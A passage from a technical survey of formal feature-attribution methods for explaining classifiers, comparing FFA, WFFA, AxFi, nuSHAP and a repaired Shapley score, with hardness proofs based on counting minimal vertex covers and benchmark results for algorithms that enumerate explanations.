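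That bound covers only the sampling of orders. Checking whether a set of features guarantees the class is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set passes if every sampled input that matches it gets the same class. This loses the guarantee about unseen inputs that motivated formal explanations. A set can also pass only because nothing else in the sample matches it, which becomes more likely as the number of features grows.

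*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* compares nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring the overlap between their top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on the iris dataset, 0.70 on mux6, 0.37 on adult and 0.00 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The paper concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which doesn't fit the first two figures. In his talk, Marques-Silva goes further and says that SHAP's results are of very poor quality. But the tools estimate different quantities, so they could disagree even if both were perfectly accurate.

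SHAP took 281 seconds per MNIST image on average and nuSHAP took 49, although SHAP was faster on several small datasets. Marques-Silva still calls nuSHAP a prototype.

### Giving credit for partial guarantees

An all-or-nothing payoff gives the same value to a set that almost guarantees the class as to one that does nothing. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, try to correct this with a score called AxFi, which starts from the CXps. Each CXp covers altered inputs in which its features have changed and so has the class. Fixing any one of its features rules out all of those inputs. A set's payoff is the number of altered inputs it rules out, divided by the number of CXps.

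There are two versions. One uses the Shapley formula and the other the Banzhaf index, which averages a feature's contribution over all sets of other features with equal weight. If $\mathbb{C}$ is the set of CXps and $w_{\mathcal{Y}}$ is the number of altered inputs that $\mathcal{Y}$ covers, the scores are

$$\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}|}\sum_{\mathcal{Y}\in\mathbb{C},\ i\in\mathcal{Y}}\frac{w_{\mathcal{Y}}}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}|}\sum_{\mathcal{Y}\in\mathbb{C},\ i\in\mathcal{Y}}\frac{w_{\mathcal{Y}}}{2^{|\mathcal{Y}|-1}}.$$

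In the paper's example, the CXps {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} cover one, four and two altered inputs respectively. The AXps are the same three pairs, so FFA gives every feature 2/3, while AxFi gives them 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Feature 3 scores highest because fixing it rules out six of the seven altered inputs.

Counting inputs makes the score depend on how finely the data divide each feature. With the three cases per feature used earlier for the income example, {Education} covers one altered input, the doctorate. {Status, Hours} covers two, because a married person can be in either of the ranges above 40 hours. Education, Status and Hours then all score 1/2. Merging those two ranges would halve the scores of Status and Hours, although the distinction matters only for people with a doctorate. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues use the proportion of altered inputs instead of the number, which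 would put Education first whether or not the ranges are merged.

Huang and colleagues accept that FFA and WFFA respect relevance, and present AxFi as a complement. On a dataset about reoffending, AxFi and WFFA often differed on the top features. AxFi took about a third as long as WFFA for a decision tree on the Adult dataset, but it took 14% longer for boosted trees on the Vehicle dataset.

### Should a feature that suffices alone come first?

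The scores differ on this example, which is not taken from these papers. A model has five yes/no features and predicts class 1 if *a* is true, or if *b* is true together with at least one of *c*, *d* and *e*. In the instance being explained, all five are true. The AXps are {*a*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} and {*b*, *e*}, and the CXps are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*, *e*}.

| Score | *a* | *b* | *c*, *d*, *e* (each) |
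|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| WFFA | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repaired Shapley | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| AxFi, Shapley version | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| AxFi, Banzhaf version | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

For the repaired Shapley score, *b* completes the guarantee when it comes before *a* but isn't first. It comes before *a* in half of the orders and first in a fifth, so its score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. Each of *c*, *d* and *e* completes the guarantee only when it comes second, directly after *b*. That happens in one in 20 orders, so each scores 0.05. The remaining 0.55 goes to *a*.

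FFA and WFFA rank *b* above *a*, although *a* can do alone what *b* can do only with help. In voting terms, they give more power to *b*, which has three votes, than to *a*, which has four, when a motion needs four votes to pass and the other members have one each.

FFA's figure is still correct as a description, since three of the four explanations contain *b*. But *b* leads because it has three interchangeable partners. With $k$ partners, FFA gives *a* a score of $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks towards 0 as $k$ grows, even though *a* remains sufficient alone. WFFA puts *b* ahead once there are more than two partners. The repaired Shapley score of *a* is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$ and that of *b* is $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{k+2}$, so *a* stays ahead for any $k$. The number of partners can depend on an arbitrary choice about how to record the data, as when Compas splits race into several yes/no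 features.

The axioms of Biradar and colleagues don't determine whether *a* or *b* should score higher. Minimal monotonicity doesn't apply because no AXp contains both features, and the Responsibility index, which ranks *a* first, is based on different axioms. Huang and colleagues propose that if every CXp containing one feature also contains another, the first can't score higher. Here the only CXp containing *b* also contains *a*, so FFA and WFFA violate this condition by scoring *b* higher.

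AxFi has the opposite weakness. Suppose the model instead predicts class 1 only if *a* is true and either *b* is true or *c*, *d* and *e* all are. This swaps the AXps and CXps. Now *a* is in every AXp, and changing it alone overturns the prediction. FFA gives *a* a score of 1 and *b* 0.5, but both versions of AxFi, as defined, give *a* 0.25 and *b* 0.375. The Responsibility index scores *a* and *b* equally. The repaired Shapley scores are still 0.55 and 0.30, because computing them from AXps or CXps gives the same result.

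Only the repaired Shapley score ranks *a* first in both models. That is a good reason to prefer it to FFA for ranking features by their power to determine a prediction, although FFA is still easier to explain to a user.

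## Computing the score exactly and approximately

The income example has only two AXps, but one 10 × 10 pixel image in the 2024 tests by Yu and colleagues had 46,576.

### Why the exact score is hard to compute

Yu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that even finding out whether a feature's score is above zero can be hard, because it means testing whether the feature is relevant. A feature is relevant if some set of features guarantees the class but stops doing so when that feature is removed. Checking the guarantee means considering all possible inputs, so the question has the form "is there a set such that, for all inputs, ...?". Problems of this form belong to a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, which is widely believed to be harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Relevance is among the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^P$ for classifiers that output 1 whenever all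 the conditions in at least one of several groups hold.

For a decision tree, though, relevance is easy to test. Each path to a different class gives a set of features that would have to change for the input to follow it. The minimal sets are the CXps, and a feature is relevant if it is in at least one of them.

This suggests a shortcut, using duality to compute the scores from the CXps without listing the AXps. In 2024, Yu and colleagues proved that this is #P-hard in general, even if every CXp has just two features. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, when each solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in #P, where "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Such a method would also prove that P = NP, because counting solutions shows whether any exist.

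The theorem can be stated in terms of graphs, with each feature as a vertex and each two-feature CXp as an edge. An AXp must share a feature with every CXp, so its vertices touch every edge and form a vertex cover. The AXps are the minimal vertex covers, and a feature's FFA score is the share of them that contain its vertex. Counting a graph's minimal vertex covers is #P-hard, which follows from Provan and Ball's 1983 work.

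The scores can sometimes be found without counting the minimal vertex covers. A graph of 20 separate edges has $2^{20}$ of them, more than a million, but each contains exactly one end of each edge, so every feature scores 1/2. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for all graphs, unless P = NP.

This proof is new and shorter than the published one. It starts with any graph with $N$ minimal vertex covers and adds a vertex $z$ joined to every existing vertex.

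- **Covers that contain $z$:** These cover all the new edges, so their other vertices must form a minimal cover of the original graph. Conversely, adding $z$ to any minimal cover of the original graph gives a minimal cover of the new one. A minimal cover never contains every vertex of the original graph, because any one of them could then be removed. So $z$ is needed for its edge to a missing vertex. There are therefore $N$ covers of this kind.
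- **Covers that don't contain $z$:** These must contain every other vertex, to cover the new edges. There is exactly one such cover, and it is minimal because each vertex is needed for its edge to $z$.

The score of $z$ is therefore

$$s=\frac{N}{N+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A fast method for computing FFA from the CXps would thus count minimal vertex covers fast, which is #P-hard.

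The published proof contains a counting error. It takes two copies of the graph and joins one vertex $v$ in the first copy to every vertex in the second. It assumes that any minimal cover containing $v$ includes a minimal cover of the first copy, but $v$ may be needed only for its edges to the second copy. If the graph is a path of three vertices with $v$ at one end, the proof counts two minimal covers containing $v$ when there are four. Its formula would then give four minimal covers for the path itself, which has only two. The theorem still holds, because the shorter proof doesn't depend on this count.

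These graphs can come from real classifiers. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that, for any collection of sets, there is a decision tree and an input whose AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the collection. For a graph, the tree can be small because it only needs to classify one input per edge differently from the explained input, namely the one that differs from it in exactly that edge's two features. Computing FFA exactly is therefore #P-hard even for decision trees, where testing relevance is easy.

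The theorem doesn't show that approximating FFA is hard. With 1,000 minimal covers, $z$ scores about 0.9990, and with 2,000 it scores about 0.9995. An estimate off by 0.01 would be too imprecise to count the covers but good enough for most explanations.

### Finding the explanations one at a time

Yu and colleagues use an algorithm based on MARCO, which was designed for sets of constraints that can't all be satisfied together. Here, the constraints describe the model, require a different class and fix the person's feature values. An AXp is a minimal set of feature values that makes the constraints contradictory, and a CXp is a minimal set whose removal makes them solvable.

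The algorithm keeps a list of AXps and a list of CXps. At each step it proposes a candidate CXp, a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every AXp found so far and doesn't contain a known CXp. A solver then checks whether changing only those features can change the class. If so, the candidate is a CXp. Otherwise, the other features guarantee the class, and the algorithm tries to discard them one by one until only an AXp is left.

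In the income example, the search can go as follows.

| Step | Candidate | Can changing only these features change the class? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No features | No | AXp {Education, Hours} |
| 2 | Education | Yes | CXp {Education} |
| 3 | Hours | No | AXp {Education, Status} |
| 4 | Status, Hours | Yes | CXp {Status, Hours} |
| 5 | None left | | Stop |

In step 1, the algorithm starts with all the features and discards Status, Relationship and the features the trees don't use. In step 3, the candidate must hit {Education, Hours} without containing Education, so it has to be Hours. The remaining features guarantee the class, and discarding the unnecessary ones leaves the second AXp. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give the same sequence for the word "accc", with letter positions in place of features.

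The algorithm can also target AXps by proposing sets of features to fix. Each set that fails to guarantee the class leads to a CXp. In the income example, this version always finds both CXps before its first AXp, whereas the version in the table finds an AXp immediately.

The same happens on a larger scale. Early candidates usually fail because the algorithm has found few explanations to guide its choice, and each failure produces an explanation of the other kind. Aiming for CXps therefore yields many AXps early.

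Those AXps also tend to be varied, because each new one must avoid every feature in the candidate, and the candidate includes at least one feature from each AXp found so far. When the algorithm searches for AXps directly, successive candidates tend to resemble each other, so the early scores can reflect one small group of similar explanations.

### Switching targets during the search

Aiming for CXps is a slow way to finish the search. Each step adds one explanation, and a complete search finds all the AXps and CXps, so the number of steps is the same whichever kind the algorithm aims for. The time per step differs. A successful candidate needs one check by the solver, while extracting an explanation of the other kind takes about one check per remaining feature. An algorithm that aims for CXps has to extract AXps, which Yu and colleagues explain in their slides is especially slow because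 the solver often has to prove that no counterexample exists, whereas extracting a CXp usually only requires finding an example.

The 2024 algorithm therefore starts by aiming for CXps and later switches to AXps. Let $\mathbb{A}^w$ and $\mathbb{C}^w$ be the last $w$ AXps and CXps found, and let $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{new}}$ be the newest CXp. The algorithm switches when either of these conditions holds:

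$$\frac{\sum_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}^w}|\mathcal{X}|}{\sum_{\mathcal{Y}\in\mathbb{C}^w}|\mathcal{Y}|}\ge\alpha
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\left||\mathcal{Y}_{\text{new}}|-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{\mathcal{Y}\in\mathbb{C}^w}|\mathcal{Y}|\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

Yu and colleagues set $w=50$, $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, so the algorithm switches if recent AXps are on average at least twice as large as recent CXps, because larger AXps take longer to extract. It also switches if the newest CXp is within one feature of the recent average size. They treat this as a sign that the sizes have settled and that the AXps found so far are varied enough, although a single CXp of typical size can meet this condition. The solver keeps everything it has learned when the target changes.

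They tested the three versions on 75 cases, 15 from each of five datasets. Three of the datasets were the 10 × 10 image sets from the 2023 tests. The fourth contained news headlines labelled as sarcastic or not, and the fifth contained tweets that might report a disaster. The models were boosted trees with 25 to 40 trees per class. The table gives averages per case, with the time needed to find the exact score.

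| Data | AXps | CXps | Aiming for AXps | Aiming for CXps | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 15,781 | 17,158 | 9,351 s | 14,787 s | 9,971 s |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 4,028 | 3,559 | 2,844 s | 7,412 s | 2,959 s |
| Chest X-rays | 8,803 | 6,149 | 1,972 s | 8,344 s | 2,016 s |
| Sarcasm | 12,542 | 488 | 670 s | 33,391 s | 975 s |
| Disaster | 22,853 | 4,792 | 1,439 s | 32,625 s | 1,626 s |
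| All 75 cases | | | 3,255 s | 19,312 s | 3,510 s |

The relative numbers of AXps and CXps help explain the running times. On the sarcasm data, AXps outnumber CXps by about 26 to 1, so aiming for CXps means extracting thousands of AXps the slow way, which took 50 times as long as aiming for AXps. On the digits 1 and 3, where the two kinds are about equally common, aiming for CXps took 1.6 times as long.

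Switching targets took 8% longer on average to reach the exact score than aiming for AXps throughout, so its advantage is better accuracy early on. For roughly the first 2% of the slowest version's running time, aiming for CXps gave a smaller average error than aiming for AXps, and the switching version was also more accurate in this period. It changed targets after 107 seconds on average. On the sarcasm data, however, aiming for AXps gave better rankings from the start.

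On another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the switching version did better than both of the others for almost the whole run. But this measure is infinite whenever an approximation gives 0 to a feature whose exact score is positive. Yu and colleagues replaced infinity with 0.5, so the result depends partly on that choice.

### Accuracy when the search stops early

The search can stop at any time, and the AXps found so far give an approximate FFA. In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared these approximate scores with the exact ones on the 10 × 10 images, using the version of the search that aims for CXps. The error in the table is the sum of the differences over all 100 pixels.

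| Images | Error after 10 s | Error after 1,200 s | Kendall's tau after 10 s | Kendall's tau after 1,200 s | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 5.74 | 2.67 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 14,265 s |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 4.16 | 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 6,835 s |
| Chest X-rays | 5.37 | 1.64 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 8,656 s |

After 10 seconds, the average error per pixel was only 0.04 to 0.06, but the rankings were still rough. On the digits 1 and 3, the ranking was barely closer to the exact one than SHAP's, which had a tau of 0.48 and took less than a second. After 20 minutes, the rankings were good, although the search had used only 8% to 18% of the average time needed to finish.

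For the full-size images, Yu and colleagues could only compare shorter searches with the two-hour one. Kendall's tau rose from 0.34–0.44 after 10 seconds to 0.87–0.92 after an hour. This is weaker evidence of accuracy because the two-hour search includes the AXps found in the first hour, so the scores could agree well even if both were far from exact.

Yu and colleagues give no bound on the error of a search that stops early, and they leave open whether the search converges quickly in general. If the search in the income example stopped after step 1, Education and Hours would score 1 and Status would score 0, so Status would look irrelevant even though it is relevant. The error can be large in the graph from the proof, where only one AXp leaves out $z$. If the search found that AXp first and stopped there, $z$ would score 0 when its exact score might be close to 1.

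Before the search finishes, any feature in an AXp already found is certain to be relevant, and any feature that forms a CXp by itself is certain to have a score of exactly 1. In the income example, the algorithm therefore determines Education's score at step 2, before it finds the second AXp.

The statistical bound for nuSHAP depends on random orders of the features, which are easier to generate than random AXps. In the earlier example with the AXps {A} and {B, C, D}, suppose an algorithm discards features in random order until only an AXp is left. It ends with {B, C, D} only if it tries to discard A first, which happens a quarter of the time. A would therefore appear in about 75% of the AXps it found, although its FFA score is 0.5, and more runs wouldn't correct this.

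### Other models and larger inputs

Exact FFA is practical for many small models. On the 11 tabular datasets used in 2023, the average number of AXps per prediction ranged from 1.4 to 33.3, and finding them all took between 0.18 and 1.89 seconds. For the logistic regression models that predict software defects from 13 or 16 features, computing the exact scores took less than a second. In these models, raising a feature's value always pushes the prediction in the same direction, so checking whether a set of features guarantees the class takes only one run of the model, with every other feature at its least favourable value.

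Other models have to be translated into logical constraints and analyzed with a solver, which can be far too slow for neural networks. *FAME* (2026) reports that exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory when looking for one minimal explanation for ResNet-2B, an image classifier with only five convolutional and two linear layers. FFA would need all the minimal explanations. *FAME* finds sets of features that guarantee the class but may not be minimal. Counting these sets wouldn't give FFA, because unnecessary features would get credit too.

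The method has made more progress with finite automata. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that finding a single AXp for an automaton takes polynomial time. They also searched for all explanations of words up to 2,557 characters long. One of the automata they used, which detects malicious network traffic, had 30,590 states. Searches that finished within the 10-minute limit took about 20 seconds on average, but around 1,000 searches on maze problems did not finish.

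They also tested the version that targets AXps with an added first step, which finds each letter that can change the result on its own. Every AXp must include these letters. This version was usually the fastest, although the added step didn't help on the mazes. For the hardest cases, targeting CXps worked better, unlike in the 2024 tests. The automata had an average of 255 CXps and 50 AXps per word, which fits the explanation that it is better to target the more numerous kind.

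Checking only a sample of inputs, as nuSHAP does for complex models, requires no constraints. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* proves that all the CXps can then be found in polynomial time and gives practical algorithms for listing AXps. FFA could use these explanations, but the guarantee would cover only the sampled inputs, as in nuSHAP. Computing the exact score would still be #P-hard, because a sample with one input per edge can reproduce any graph in the proof.
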